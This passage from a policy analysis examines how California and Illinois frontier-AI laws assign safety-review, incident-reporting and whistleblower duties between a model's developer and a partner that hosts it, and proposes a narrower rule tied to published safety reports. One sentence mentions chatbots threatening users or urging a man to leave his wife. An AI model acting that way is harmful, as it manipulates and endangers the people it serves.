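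None of the four laws requires the joint review, but California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If the lab had promised in its framework that the joint board would review every frontier model, and then released one without a review, it could face a penalty. Musk's lawyers accuse OpenAI of this kind of conduct over GPT-4 Turbo. In the example, however, the partner skipped the review, and it had never published the lab's framework or publicly promised to follow it.

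Accident reporting has a similar weakness. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. When a partner hosts the model, the lab may not see users' conversations, in which case its 72 hours don't begin until somebody tells it about the incident. A partner that says nothing delays the report without breaking a reporting duty of its own. The lab can close this gap with a contract that requires the partner to report incidents to it within a day.

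Many failures wouldn't need to be reported, because California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model. A chatbot threatening users or urging a man to leave his wife would normally fall outside it. Those users couldn't sue under the Illinois act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, though ordinary consumer and product-liability law might still help them.

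California's protection for whistleblowers also depends on who employs them. It covers certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A lab employee who reported that the lab had ignored its framework could qualify, but an engineer at a partner that has trained no frontier model wouldn't, even if that engineer was the only person who knew about the early release.

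These laws came too late to apply to Microsoft's test in India, and some wouldn't have covered GPT-4 anyway. OpenAI never published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the American threshold.

### Who should bear the duty

Duties that concern the model itself fit most naturally with the lab, which knows how it trained the model and can change that training. One thorough test by the lab can serve thousands of companies that use the same version. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its appointments desk can't sensibly check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators also have fewer companies to watch if these duties fall on labs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*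 reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, although analysts expect more than 200 by 2030.

A lab can only carry out a duty over something it controls, and it controls little once a partner hosts the model. Holding the lab responsible would work if the lab could refuse to supply a careless partner, but Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing power suggests that OpenAI could not easily have refused. The penalties are also small compared with the sums involved. California's maximum of $1 million is about what Microsoft received from OpenAI every 13 minutes in the quarter to September 2026.

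Moving the whole duty to the releasing company would create other problems. Small companies would have to test AI models they don't understand, or stop using them. The lab might also do less safety work if it knew that someone else had to finish it, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy's model gives less reason to worry about this, but neither model supports removing the lab's duties.

A narrower duty would cover the example. The law could bar a large company that hosts a frontier model from offering a version to the public until the lab has published its safety report on that version. The partner would only have to check that the report existed and matched the version on its servers, which wouldn't require understanding the lab's tests. If the partner retrained the model, it would have to test the new version itself. The partner could still press the lab to publish sooner, so the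 rule would work best if an outside auditor also checked the lab's report.
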